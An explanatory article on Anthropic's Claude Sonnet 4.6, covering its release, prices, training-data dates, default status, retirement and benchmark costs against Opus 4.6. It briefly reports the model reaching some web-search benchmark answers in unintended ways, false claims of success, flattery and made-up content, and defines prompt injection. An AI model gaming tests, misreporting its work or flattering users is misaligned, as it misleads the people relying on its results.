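# Claude Sonnet 4.6: Anthropic's default model of February 2026

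## The release of 17 February 2026 and the models around it

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a large language model, a program that learns the patterns of language from a large amount of text and then generates replies to what a user types. Anthropic, an American AI company, released it on 17 February 2026 as the middle model of its Claude family, between the smaller, cheaper Haiku line and the larger, more expensive Opus line.

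According to Anthropic's announcement of 17 February 2026, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the model was available that day on all Claude plans, including free ones, and in Claude Cowork, a tool for office tasks, and Claude Code, a tool for programming. It became the default on the Free and Pro plans, meaning that it answers when a user has not picked a model. Companies could also build it into their own software, either directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 have since followed it, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page in Anthropic's developer documentation is now labelled "legacy".

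### How such a model works

Anthropic builds a Claude model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word from the words before it. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a model at this point is not very good at answering questions or following instructions, so in post-training Anthropic trains it further on examples and feedback until it behaves like an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more candidate answers and the training shifts the model towards the kind they ranked higher. In a variant, an AI model judges the answers instead.

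In its summary of Sonnet 4.6 on the Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists training with AI feedback and training on character traits from Claude's Constitution, the company's document on how Claude should behave. The summary of Opus 4.6 also lists human feedback. It is unclear whether this reflects a real difference, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two models' training methods as similar.

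Claude processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates a token to about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Willison's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), posted on his software blog the day of the release, gave the default window as 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. Developers could extend it to a million tokens in beta, at a higher price.

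Those developers reach the model through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends a request, Anthropic's servers return an answer, and Anthropic bills for the input tokens and, at a higher rate, the output tokens.

Cost matters most for agents, which are models that work on a task over many turns and use more tokens with each one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent as calling tools, changing things and adapting to intermediate results. To fix a software bug, an agent will open files, edit the code, run the tests, read the errors and try again.

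A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. OSWorld, for example, consists of hundreds of tasks in ordinary software such as Chrome and LibreOffice, running on a simulated computer. A known weakness of benchmarks is contamination. If the questions and answers are online, they may have been in the model's training data, and the model may be repeating answers from memory. Anthropic acknowledges that this could affect many of the tests it ran on Sonnet 4.6.

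Anthropic publishes most of its results in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests at release. The card for Sonnet 4.6 is more than 130 pages long. Outside organisations ran some of the tests and Anthropic ran the others, so much of the detailed evidence on release day came from the company selling the model. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic slightly lowered two web-search scores in the card after an improved check for cheating revealed answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

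### The line-up and the prices

Sonnet 4.6 came out during a busy few months of model releases and is compared here with three earlier Claude models. The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Released | Input | Output | Reliable knowledge up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | $3 | $15 | January 2025 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | $5 | $25 | March 2025 |
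| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | $5 | $25 | May 2025 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | $3 | $15 | August 2025 or May 2025 (Anthropic gives both) |

Sonnet 4.5 was the direct predecessor of Sonnet 4.6. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, reported that Anthropic described it as a step forward in coding and autonomous work. Opus 4.5 was the company's best model in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 replaced it twelve days before Sonnet 4.6 came out. The word "Opus" is therefore ambiguous in coverage of the release, since Sonnet 4.6 could beat Opus 4.5, the previous flagship, and still trail Opus 4.6.

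The list price of Sonnet 4.6 was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic had charged the same for Sonnet 4.5 and, according to its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's announcement of the larger model, *Claude Opus 4.6*, lists prices of $5 and $25, so Sonnet 4.6 was 40% cheaper for both input and output. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 4.5 cents on Sonnet 4.6 and 7.5 cents on Opus 4.6.

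Anthropic's standard discounts leave that ratio alone. It takes 50% off for work that can wait (the Batch API) and charges a tenth of the input price for text that it has recently processed and stored, and it applies both rules to both models. There was one complication at launch, hence the words "starting at" in the announcement: requests above 200,000 tokens cost extra until March 2026, when, as The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows* reported, the company abolished the surcharge. (Comparisons with later models need more care. From Opus 4.7 on, Anthropic cuts text into tokens in a new way that can produce up to 35% more of them from the same text.)

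The press also reported a much larger discount. VentureBeat's headline, *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 matches flagship AI performance at one-fifth the cost*, is wrong about the cost because the article prices "flagship Opus models" at $15 and $75 per million tokens, which is what Anthropic charged for the earlier Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. "One-fifth" was correct in October 2025, when Anthropic's price table listed Opus 4.1 at $15/$75 and Sonnet 4.5 at $3/$15.

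VentureBeat's price comparison had been out of date since 24 November 2025, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* set the new Opus price at $5/$25. The Decoder reported the cut in *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*, and Willison (2025) called the new pricing "a big relief" in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Opus 4.6 kept the same price. VentureBeat therefore compared Sonnet 4.6's test scores with those of Opus 4.6, but its price with that of a model two releases older. Willison gave both sets of prices correctly on release day, as did ITPro's *Anthropic promises ‘Opus-level’ reasoning with new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model*.

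VentureBeat gave the example of a company whose agent processes 10 million tokens a day. If all of them were input tokens, Sonnet 4.6 would cost $30 a day and Opus 4.6 would cost $50, a saving of $20. The article's figures imply a saving of $120 because they mistakenly use the old Opus price, at which the same tokens would cost $150. The larger price change had come twelve weeks before the Sonnet release, when Anthropic made Opus cheaper, though VentureBeat called the release "a seismic repricing event". The 40% saving is per token, and it can shrink for a finished task if Sonnet uses more tokens than Opus.

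### What went into the training, and when it stops

According to the system card, Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.6 on public web pages, non-public data from other companies, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, conversations of users who had agreed to this use, and material that Anthropic generated itself. The company runs its own crawler to collect web pages automatically. Anthropic says the crawler respects the standard file in which site owners can refuse collection and doesn't access pages behind a password or login. Anthropic then removed duplicates and filtered the data.

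It is unclear how recent this material is, because Anthropic has published conflicting dates. The system card gives May 2025 as the end date for the public web data. The Transparency Hub gives the same month as the knowledge cutoff, the point up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. But the developer documentation gives August 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and January 2026 as the "training data cutoff". The August date is not a later correction, since Willison quoted it on the day of release.

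Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* distinguishes the full period covered by a model's training data from the shorter period for which its knowledge is reliable, so two dates for one model need not contradict each other. Sonnet 4.5 had public data through July 2025 but reliable knowledge only through January. That order makes sense because people keep writing about events for months afterwards, so the last months before the data ends are thinly covered. If the system card is right, Sonnet 4.6's reliable knowledge would instead extend three months past the end of its web data. Its non-public sources could contain newer material, but it is difficult to see how they would make up for three missing months of the public web.

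A clerical error seems more likely. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the training data of Opus 4.6 in the same words, including the May 2025 date, and the developer documentation also listed May 2025 for Opus 4.6. Someone may have copied the passage to Sonnet 4.6 without changing the date. This is a guess, and Anthropic has had chances to settle the matter. When it revised the system card in March, it moved the section on training data but left the date unchanged. The Hub's 2 October 2026 edition still gave May 2025.

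The difference matters little to an ordinary user. The model may not answer a question about July 2025 well from memory, but a web search will fix that. The difference matters more when interpreting test scores, because if the training data runs to January 2026 instead of May 2025, it could include benchmark answers from up to eight more months.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's main claim in its announcement was that Sonnet 4.6 "approaches Opus-level intelligence" at a price that makes it practical for far more tasks. The company also wrote that the model could now do work, including office work, that previously required an Opus model. Anthropic is more reserved in the system card, where it reports that Sonnet 4.6 approached or matched Opus 4.6 in several evaluations but is "not a frontier model", meaning that it does not broadly advance on the industry's best models.

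For coding, Anthropic relied on early users, who preferred Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5 59% of the time. They also reported fewer false claims of success and less needless complexity. These figures are striking for a mid-priced model, but in the announcement Anthropic did not give the number of testers or a similar percentage against Opus 4.6.

Anthropic claimed "human-level capability" in some computer use tasks, where the model operates software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its examples included navigating a complex spreadsheet and filling in a web form with several steps. It conceded that the model still lagged behind the most skilled people. It also claimed a major improvement over Sonnet 4.5 in resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page for the model to follow. It said Sonnet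 4.6 resisted these attacks about as well as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also claimed that the model "reasons effectively across all that context" in the million-token window, and so plans better over long periods. Its evidence was a simulated business competition between AI models, in which Sonnet 4.6 spent heavily for ten months, then turned to making a profit and finished well ahead.

Several of the strongest claims about office work come from customers whom Anthropic quoted. For instance, ITPro attributes the claim that Sonnet 4.6 matches Opus 4.6 at reading company documents to Hanling Tang of the data company Databricks. These customers know their own workloads well, but Anthropic chose which of their remarks to publish.

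Anthropic judged the model "as safe as, or safer than" its other recent models. The company's researchers saw "no signs of major concerns around high-stakes forms of misalignment", in which a model acts against the intentions of the people it works for in ways that could do serious harm. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 under the same safeguards as Opus 4.6.

VentureBeat concluded that Sonnet 4.6 "largely eliminates" the choice between better results and lower cost. But Anthropic still recommended Opus 4.6 for tasks that need the deepest reasoning, such as restructuring a large body of code, coordinating several agents, and problems "where getting it just right is paramount".

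## The default model for free and Pro users, and how it was replaced

On 17 February 2026, Anthropic made Sonnet 4.6 the default model for Free and Pro users in the claude.ai chat app and Claude Cowork. People on the more expensive plans (Max for heavy individual use, Team and Enterprise for organisations) could also use the model, but Anthropic didn't name it as their default in the announcement.

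### What the default covered

Free users probably got the new default only in chat, because they apparently had no access to Cowork. Anthropic opened Cowork to Max subscribers on 12 January 2026 and to Pro subscribers on 16 January, according to its *Release notes*, which list no extension to the Free plan before the Sonnet release. On 22 August, Anthropic's price list still showed Cowork as a benefit starting with the Pro plan, according to a copy in ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*.

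Users could override the default by picking another model from the menu, which still included Sonnet 4.5 for some time. In Claude Code they could also change the effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer. In the spring, users complained that Claude's answers had become less accurate. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it had adjusted Claude Code's default level of reasoning, but denied that it did so because of a shortage of computing power. The company pointed to a 6 March post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explaining that users could choose low effort for speed or high effort for more intelligence, and that the program would remember their choice.

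Anthropic set the default model separately for each product. In October 2025 it made Haiku 4.5 the default in its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, and on 5 February 2026 it moved its Excel add-in to Opus 4.6.

All the plans had usage limits, but it is hard to say how many questions a free user could ask Sonnet 4.6 in a day. The August price list gives the limits only in relative terms. Pro, at $20 a month or $17 with an annual subscription, came with "more usage than Free", and Max, from $100 a month, with five or twenty times the usage of Pro. The list also dates from after Sonnet 4.6 was replaced as the default. Anthropic raised its limits when it released the next Sonnet in June, so the February limits were probably lower.

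Free and Pro users therefore had the same default model in chat, but Pro users could do more with it. Claude in Chrome had been available on all paid plans, but not the free one, since December 2025. On 23 March 2026 Anthropic let Pro and Max users give Claude control of their computers through Cowork and Claude Code. Computer use was one of the main selling points of Sonnet 4.6, but free users could do little with it in Anthropic's own apps.

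### The four features on the free plan

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that the free tier "now includes file creation, connectors, skills, and compaction".

File creation lets users ask Claude for a finished document instead of text to copy and paste. Claude can create and edit Word documents, Excel spreadsheets, PowerPoint presentations and PDFs, according to PCWorld's *Claude looks even better as free users get more features* (2026).

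Connectors let Claude work with what a user keeps in other services. 9to5Mac named Slack, Notion, Canva, Figma and Google Workspace among the options. Free users could choose from a directory of more than 50 connectors, according to Operator's Toolkit (2026), a business guide to Claude, but needed a paid plan to add their own by entering its address.

A skill is a set of instructions that Claude can reuse, so the user doesn't have to explain the same job every time. For instance, someone who writes a monthly report could store its structure and house style as a skill. Compaction summarises the earlier part of a long chat so that the conversation can continue.

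Free users already had three of the four features when Sonnet 4.6 was released on 17 February. Anthropic announced on X on 11 February that file creation, connectors and skills were "all now available without a subscription", according to a copy of the post in the newsletter Product Compass. Anthropic had added the fourth feature, compaction, to its apps on 24 November 2025, but the release note doesn't say which plans received it. Free users probably had it before Sonnet 4.6 too, because 9to5Mac's list of the February additions to the free plan includes longer conversations, which sounds like the same feature.

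Business Today (2026) reported that file creation ran on Sonnet 4.5 when it opened to free users. Less than a week later, on 17 February, Sonnet 4.6 became their default model.

Press reports connected the more generous free plan with advertising in ChatGPT. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features* (2026), Anthropic's announcement came two days after OpenAI said it was starting to show ads to ChatGPT users on the free plan or the cheapest subscription, Go. Anthropic had promised a week earlier to keep Claude free of ads. MacRumors read the new features as part of an effort to attract people who don't want ads in a chatbot. Business Today also mentioned OpenAI's plans.

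The timing fits that reading, but it is the outlets' interpretation, and Anthropic's post on X mentions neither ads nor OpenAI. The company continued to move features to the free plan. On 2 March it gave free users memory, which lets Claude draw on earlier chats.

### The removal of Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 stayed in the apps for a while after it stopped being the default, but the date of its removal is disputed. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Pulls Sonnet 4.5 from Claude Apps, Forces Users to 4.6* (2026), a trade blog post, the model disappeared from the web and desktop apps on 6 March 2026 without a formal announcement.

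Sonnet 4.5 was more likely removed in late May. Shelar (2026), in *Anthropic to Remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 From Claude.ai Chat*, reported on 22 May that the removal would start on 26 May, and that users were sharing screenshots of the notice on Reddit. PulseAugur's news timeline for the model, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also dates the removal to 26 May. AI Productivity, the blog that gave the March date, later reported in *Anthropic Extends Claude Sonnet 4.5 Deprecation by Three Days to May 18* (2026) that a deadline for Sonnet 4.5 had moved from 15 to 18 May. Some users may have lost the model temporarily in March, or the blog's first report may have been wrong. Anthropic's release notes list the removal of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from the menu in January but have no entry for Sonnet 4.5.

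The May post on AI Productivity also wrongly told developers that they were about to lose API access to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company did not deprecate the model on the API until 30 September and set its retirement for 30 November. People attached to Sonnet 4.5 could therefore keep using it through the API for another six months if they were willing to pay by the token.

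Shelar reported that writers and people who held long conversations preferred Sonnet 4.5's tone and creative writing, and found Sonnet 4.6 more rigid in storytelling and role-play. Some kept their old chats, hoping those chats would stay on the old model. Others circulated a petition asking Anthropic to preserve Sonnet 4.5 permanently for paying subscribers. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Shelar's request for comment.

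AI Productivity reports more specific complaints that Sonnet 4.6 put less thought into plot and character, relied on generic phrases and followed complicated creative instructions less closely. Some users got better results by adding "think harder" to their prompts, though not reliably.

One possible explanation is a change in how the amount of reasoning is set. Sonnet 4.5 had extended thinking, a mode users could switch on to have the model write out its reasoning before answering. Shelar reported that Sonnet 4.6 replaced this with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines when and for how long to reason. On the API, Sonnet 4.6 supported both modes at launch. If the model treated a request for a story as easy and reasoned only briefly, that would explain both the thin characters and why "think harder" partly worked. This is a guess, and neither article includes a controlled comparison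 of the two models.

The complaints are weak evidence of how common the problem was, because both articles relay what users wrote online and neither includes a count of dissatisfied users or a blind test. The complaints are also compatible with the preference of Anthropic's early testers for Sonnet 4.6. Those testers were programming in Claude Code, and a model can get better at fixing software while its dialogue gets worse to some readers' taste.

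Anthropic says in its documentation that it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges the downside that people who value a particular model have to switch to another. The company has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its old models, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

### Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5

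On 30 June 2026 Anthropic released Sonnet 5 and made it the default for Free and Pro users. It again offered the new model on the higher plans without calling it their default. Sonnet 4.6 had been the default for 19 weeks, though users who switched reluctantly on 26 May had it as their default for only five.

Anthropic presented Sonnet 5 as a substantial improvement in reasoning, tool use, coding and office work. Early testers told the company that the model finished complex tasks that earlier Sonnet models had left unfinished. In Anthropic's safety tests, it made things up and flattered users less often than Sonnet 4.6.

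Sonnet 5 was also cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), developers would pay $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 31 August, and then the usual Sonnet price of $3 and $15. On 10 August Anthropic made the lower price permanent.

The new price per token is a third lower than Sonnet 4.6's. The request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens that cost 4.5 cents on Sonnet 4.6 would cost 3 cents. If the newer models' way of splitting text adds the full 35% to the token count, the request would cost about 4 cents, only 10% less than on Sonnet 4.6.

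Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September at the same price per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that it runs more than 30% faster than Sonnet 5 and costs up to 30% less per task because it typically needs far fewer tokens for the same work. It is available to all claude.ai users, including those on the free plan.

The price of Sonnet 4.6 has not changed. Anthropic now charges 50% more per token for it than for Sonnet 5.5, and only a quarter less than the $4 and $20 it charges for Opus 5.5, the current model in the larger line. A developer who has built and tested a product around Sonnet 4.6 may still have reason to keep it for a while.

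### Where Sonnet 4.6 remains, and until when

GitHub withdrew the model before Anthropic did. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, offers models from several developers. On 1 September, GitHub (2026) removed Sonnet 4.6 from most of Copilot, along with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and suggested Sonnet 5 as the replacement for both Sonnets. Individual subscribers on annual plans kept Sonnet 4.6 so that they would "retain a Sonnet offering", according to GitHub's advance notice (GitHub, 2026). This suggests that their plans did not include Sonnet 5.

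Anthropic announced the withdrawal of Sonnet 4.6 in November. GeekRadar's *Claude drops Sonnet 4.6 from the menu* (2026) gives the schedule, based on the company's changelog and support notice. The API date comes from Anthropic's documentation.

| Where | Who | Status of Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Most customers | Withdrawn on 1 September 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Individuals on annual plans | Still available after that date |
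| Claude chat and Cowork | Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | Scheduled to leave the menu on 8 December 2026 |
| Claude Code | Pro, Max and Ultra | Scheduled to leave the model list on 17 December 2026 |
| Claude and Claude Code | Team and Enterprise | Remains available |
| Anthropic's API | Developers | Retirement no sooner than 17 February 2027 |

Under this schedule, users of the individual plans keep their old conversations and can continue them with Sonnet 5.5 or their default model. In Cowork, users can set a model for each scheduled job, and according to GeekRadar, Anthropic warned that some jobs would not switch automatically. Users may also have to change the model by hand in Claude Code sessions that began on Sonnet 4.6.

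Anthropic could retire Sonnet 4.6 from the API on 17 February 2027 at the earliest. It promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so it would have to announce that date by 19 December 2026. The retirement may well come later. Anthropic gave notice for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 at about the first anniversary of each release, and set the retirement dates roughly two months after the notice. If it does the same with Sonnet 4.6, the model will remain on the API until about April 2027. Amazon sets its own dates for its Bedrock service, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages, so some companies could lose access earlier or later.

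## How close Sonnet 4.6 came to Opus 4.6, and what that cost per task

The main argument for Sonnet 4.6 was that it could do much of Opus 4.6's work at a 40% lower price per token. The saving on a finished task was often smaller, because Sonnet 4.6 tended to use far more tokens.

### How thinking and effort change the bill

Anthropic calls the reasoning a model writes before it answers "thinking" and bills it at the same output rate as the answer. A question with a two-line answer can therefore cost as much as an essay if the model reasons for several pages first.

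With extended thinking, the older mode, the developer sets a budget for the most tokens the model may use on reasoning, and so has to guess in advance how hard the questions will be. With adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.6, the model adjusts how much it reasons based on its own estimate of the difficulty.

The developer steers adaptive thinking with the effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects every token the model produces, including its answers and tool calls. At low effort, an agent makes fewer tool calls and starts without explaining its plan. At high effort, it may make more calls and write a detailed summary of its changes. The setting also works with thinking switched off.

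Sonnet 4.6 has four effort levels. In the table below, the second column follows AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, and the third follows Anthropic's advice.

| Effort | When the model thinks | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Skips thinking on simple tasks | Chat and high-volume work where speed matters |
| Medium | May skip it on very simple requests | Most applications, including coding agents |
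| High (default) | Always | Complex reasoning where quality matters more than cost |
| Max | Always, with no limit on depth | Tasks that need the model's full capability |

Sonnet 4.6 defaults to high effort, one level above what Anthropic recommends for most applications. Anthropic advises developers to set the effort level explicitly to avoid unexpected delays. It also warns subscribers who use the Claude apps that higher effort uses up their limits faster.

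Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a customer can't tell from a price list what a task will cost. Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens. If Opus 4.6 writes 2,000 tokens of thinking and answer, the request costs 10 cents. If Sonnet 4.6 uses 6,000 tokens for the same job, it costs 12 cents, despite the lower price per token.

The effect is larger for agents. At each step, the agent's program sends the model the conversation so far, including the results of earlier steps, and Anthropic bills for it as input. If every step adds the same amount of text, an agent that takes twice as many steps sends about four times as much input in total. Anthropic's discount for recently stored text makes the bill much smaller, but the input still grows the same way.

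### General reasoning and knowledge

The Anthropic system card compares the models on three well-known tests of reasoning and knowledge, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at max effort:

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 58.3% | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.9% | 91.3% | 83.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 33.2% | 40.0% | 17.7% |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from two or three pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities.

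Sonnet 4.6 closed about 80% of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the first two tests, and 70% on Humanity's Last Exam. It also beat Opus 4.5 on all three, by more than 20 points on ARC-AGI-2 (58.3% to 37.6%).

Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve on every benchmark. On MMMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects in 14 languages other than English, it scored 89.3%, slightly below Sonnet 4.5's 89.5%. Opus 4.6 scored 91.1%.

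Independent results also put Sonnet 4.6 close behind Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives it 153 points on a combined capability index, compared with 156 for Opus 4.6. The gap is wide on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 36% and Opus 4.6 scored 47%. Size probably explains this gap, since larger models tend to remember more facts. The gap matters less when the model can search the web. Sonnet 4.6 ranked fourth of the 160 models Epoch AI tracked when it came out, and now shares 55th place among 242.

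More effort did not always produce a better score. On ARC-AGI-2, Sonnet 4.6 got 60.4% at high effort, two points more than at max. The difference may be chance, but Opus 4.6 also did slightly better at high effort (69.2%). Sonnet 4.6 also did better at high effort (27.9%) than at max (26.4%) on OpenRCA, a test of finding the cause of software failures. On a test of financial research, the score was higher at max effort (63.3%) than at high (61.4%).

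At max effort, Sonnet 4.6 cost $2.72 per ARC-AGI-2 task, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Gives You Flexibility* (2026). That is the price of about 180,000 output tokens. Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.6, as Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize expected, but he was surprised that it cost about as much. After asking Anthropic, he suggested that the cause was the thinking budget of 120,000 tokens, because models use nearly all of their budget on hard problems. Mowshowitz thinks Sonnet 4.6 treated max effort as an instruction to use extra tokens even when they didn't help.

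### GDPval-AA: level with Opus on office tasks

Sonnet 4.6's best result came on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs using tasks from OpenAI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned real work into tasks, each with a request, reference files and a finished product. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. One task is to produce a stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and monitor goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

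OpenAI published 220 of its 1,320 tasks, and Artificial Analysis uses those. It gives each model a command line and web access, and the model works in steps until it submits its files. A judge then compares two models' files for the same task without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis turns the wins, losses and ties into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 4.6 - New leader in GDPval-AA*, reported a rating of 1633 for Sonnet 4.6, from tests it ran with Anthropic before the release. Opus 4.6 had 1606, Opus 4.5 had 1416 and Sonnet 4.5 had 1276. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated *d* points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Sonnet 4.6 should therefore win 54% of its comparisons with Opus 4.6 and 89% of those with Sonnet 4.5.

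Artificial Analysis also noted that Sonnet 4.6's rating lay within the 95% confidence interval of Opus 4.6, so Sonnet's first place on the leaderboard doesn't show that it was better. But the mid-priced model did perform about as well as the flagship on these tasks, and far better than its own predecessor.

The judge was an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In OpenAI's original study, human experts spent more than an hour judging each comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to judge, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro may be a better or worse judge than OpenAI's model. If it prefers one company's style, that should matter little when comparing two Claude models, but it could affect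 their lead over other companies' models.

The tasks are also more self-contained than most office work. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the model gets one attempt, with no colleague to consult and no client who changes the brief. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request left out some of the context.

(Artificial Analysis has since changed both the judges and the scale, so current ratings are not comparable with those of February. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 and Sonnet 5.5 has 1838. The uncertainty on each rating is about 25 points, so the middle model is again roughly level with the large one.)

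### The break-even point

Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million tokens to get its GDPval-AA result, or nearly 1.3 million per task. Opus 4.6 used 160 million at equivalent settings, and Sonnet 4.5 used 58 million with extended thinking. Artificial Analysis found that the test cost slightly more to run on Sonnet 4.6 than on Opus 4.6.

The arithmetic is simple because Opus 4.6 costs 5/3 as much as Sonnet 4.6 for both input ($5 against $3) and output ($25 against $15). If the two models use a similar mix of input and output, then

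cost of Sonnet ÷ cost of Opus = 0.6 × (tokens used by Sonnet ÷ tokens used by Opus).

Sonnet is cheaper than Opus if it uses less than 5/3 (about 1.67) times as many tokens. On GDPval-AA it used 1.75 times as many, which would make it 5% more expensive, consistent with the firm's description of its cost as "slightly" higher.

A day later, Artificial Analysis published results for its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests of agentic work, coding and scientific reasoning into one score. The figures below come from its *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026). Artificial Analysis ran both 4.6 models at max effort.

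| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 51 | 53 | 43 |
| Output tokens | 74 million | 58 million | 25 million |
| Cost of running the index | $2,088 | $2,486 | about $733 |

This time Sonnet 4.6 used 1.28 times as many output tokens as Opus 4.6, which kept it below the break-even point. It cost 16% less than Opus, although its list price is 40% lower. Humanity's Last Exam accounted for 47 million of Sonnet's 74 million output tokens, though the firm says Sonnet was less economical with tokens on most of the tests.

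On output alone, Sonnet 4.6 would have been 23% cheaper, at $1,110 against $1,450 for Opus at list prices. The rest of the difference must come from input. That leaves $978 for Sonnet's input and $1,036 for Opus's, which would buy about 326 million and 207 million tokens respectively. Sonnet evidently used about 1.57 times as much input as Opus, as well as producing more output, perhaps because it took more steps in the agentic tests. The firm's totals leave out Anthropic's discount for stored text. A developer who uses the discount would pay less for either model, and Sonnet's price advantage would probably move closer to 23%.

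Sonnet 4.6 compares less well with older models. It cost nearly three times as much to run as Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had kept the price per token the same. Opus 4.5 was seven points ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on the index, which puts it at 50, one point below Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 used 29 million output tokens. Those tokens would cost $725 at Opus prices, against $1,110 for the output of Sonnet 4.6. Someone happy with Opus 4.5 may have saved little by moving to Sonnet 4.6 at max effort, despite its lower price per token.

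Artificial Analysis concluded that the range of uses for which Sonnet made more sense than Opus was "narrower than ever". For agentic work, the firm's summary credited Sonnet 4.6 with the better ratio of price to performance and described it as slightly cheaper than Opus. That is a little inconsistent with the firm's finding the day before that Sonnet was slightly more expensive on GDPval-AA.

### Near-Opus performance at Sonnet prices?

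VentureBeat summed up the release as "near-flagship intelligence at mid-tier cost", which is mostly right about the intelligence. Sonnet 4.6 was two points behind Opus 4.6 on the index and level with it on office tasks, but clearly weaker on novel puzzles, very hard questions and factual recall.

Sonnet 4.6 was cheaper than Opus 4.6 per token, but often offered little or no saving per task. At max effort, it cost 16% less than Opus on the index, about the same on ARC-AGI-2 and slightly more on GDPval-AA. The saving was larger for some tasks. A run of the simulated vending business cost $265 on Sonnet and $682 on Opus, a 61% difference, so Sonnet must also have used fewer tokens there.

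Most developers would not use max effort for everyday work, so these figures probably overstate what they paid for Sonnet 4.6. At launch, Anthropic recommended that people moving from Sonnet 4.5 try the full range of effort settings, and said the model performed strongly at any of them, even with extended thinking off. The scores at high effort partly support this. Sonnet scored no lower than at max effort on ARC-AGI-2 or OpenRCA, and its 61.4% in financial research was still above Opus 4.6's 60.1%. But the system card doesn't give the cost of these high-effort runs, and it has no comparable results for medium effort, the level Anthropic recommends.

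Lower effort also makes Opus cheaper, so it doesn't necessarily bring back the 40% saving. The saving still depends on the ratio between the two models' token use. The only direct evidence is from GDPval-AA, where Artificial Analysis also ran both models without thinking, and Sonnet was again slightly more expensive than Opus.

The saving should be close to the full 40% when the task fixes the number of tokens. If a company pulls a date and an amount out of each of 100,000 invoices, for example, nearly all the tokens are input, and the answers are short with either model. Sonnet also has an advantage when people are waiting for a reply. Ed Hendel, whose company uses Claude to talk to people on the phone, told Mowshowitz that with thinking disabled, Sonnet 4.6 began its answers about as quickly as Haiku 4.5, the small model.

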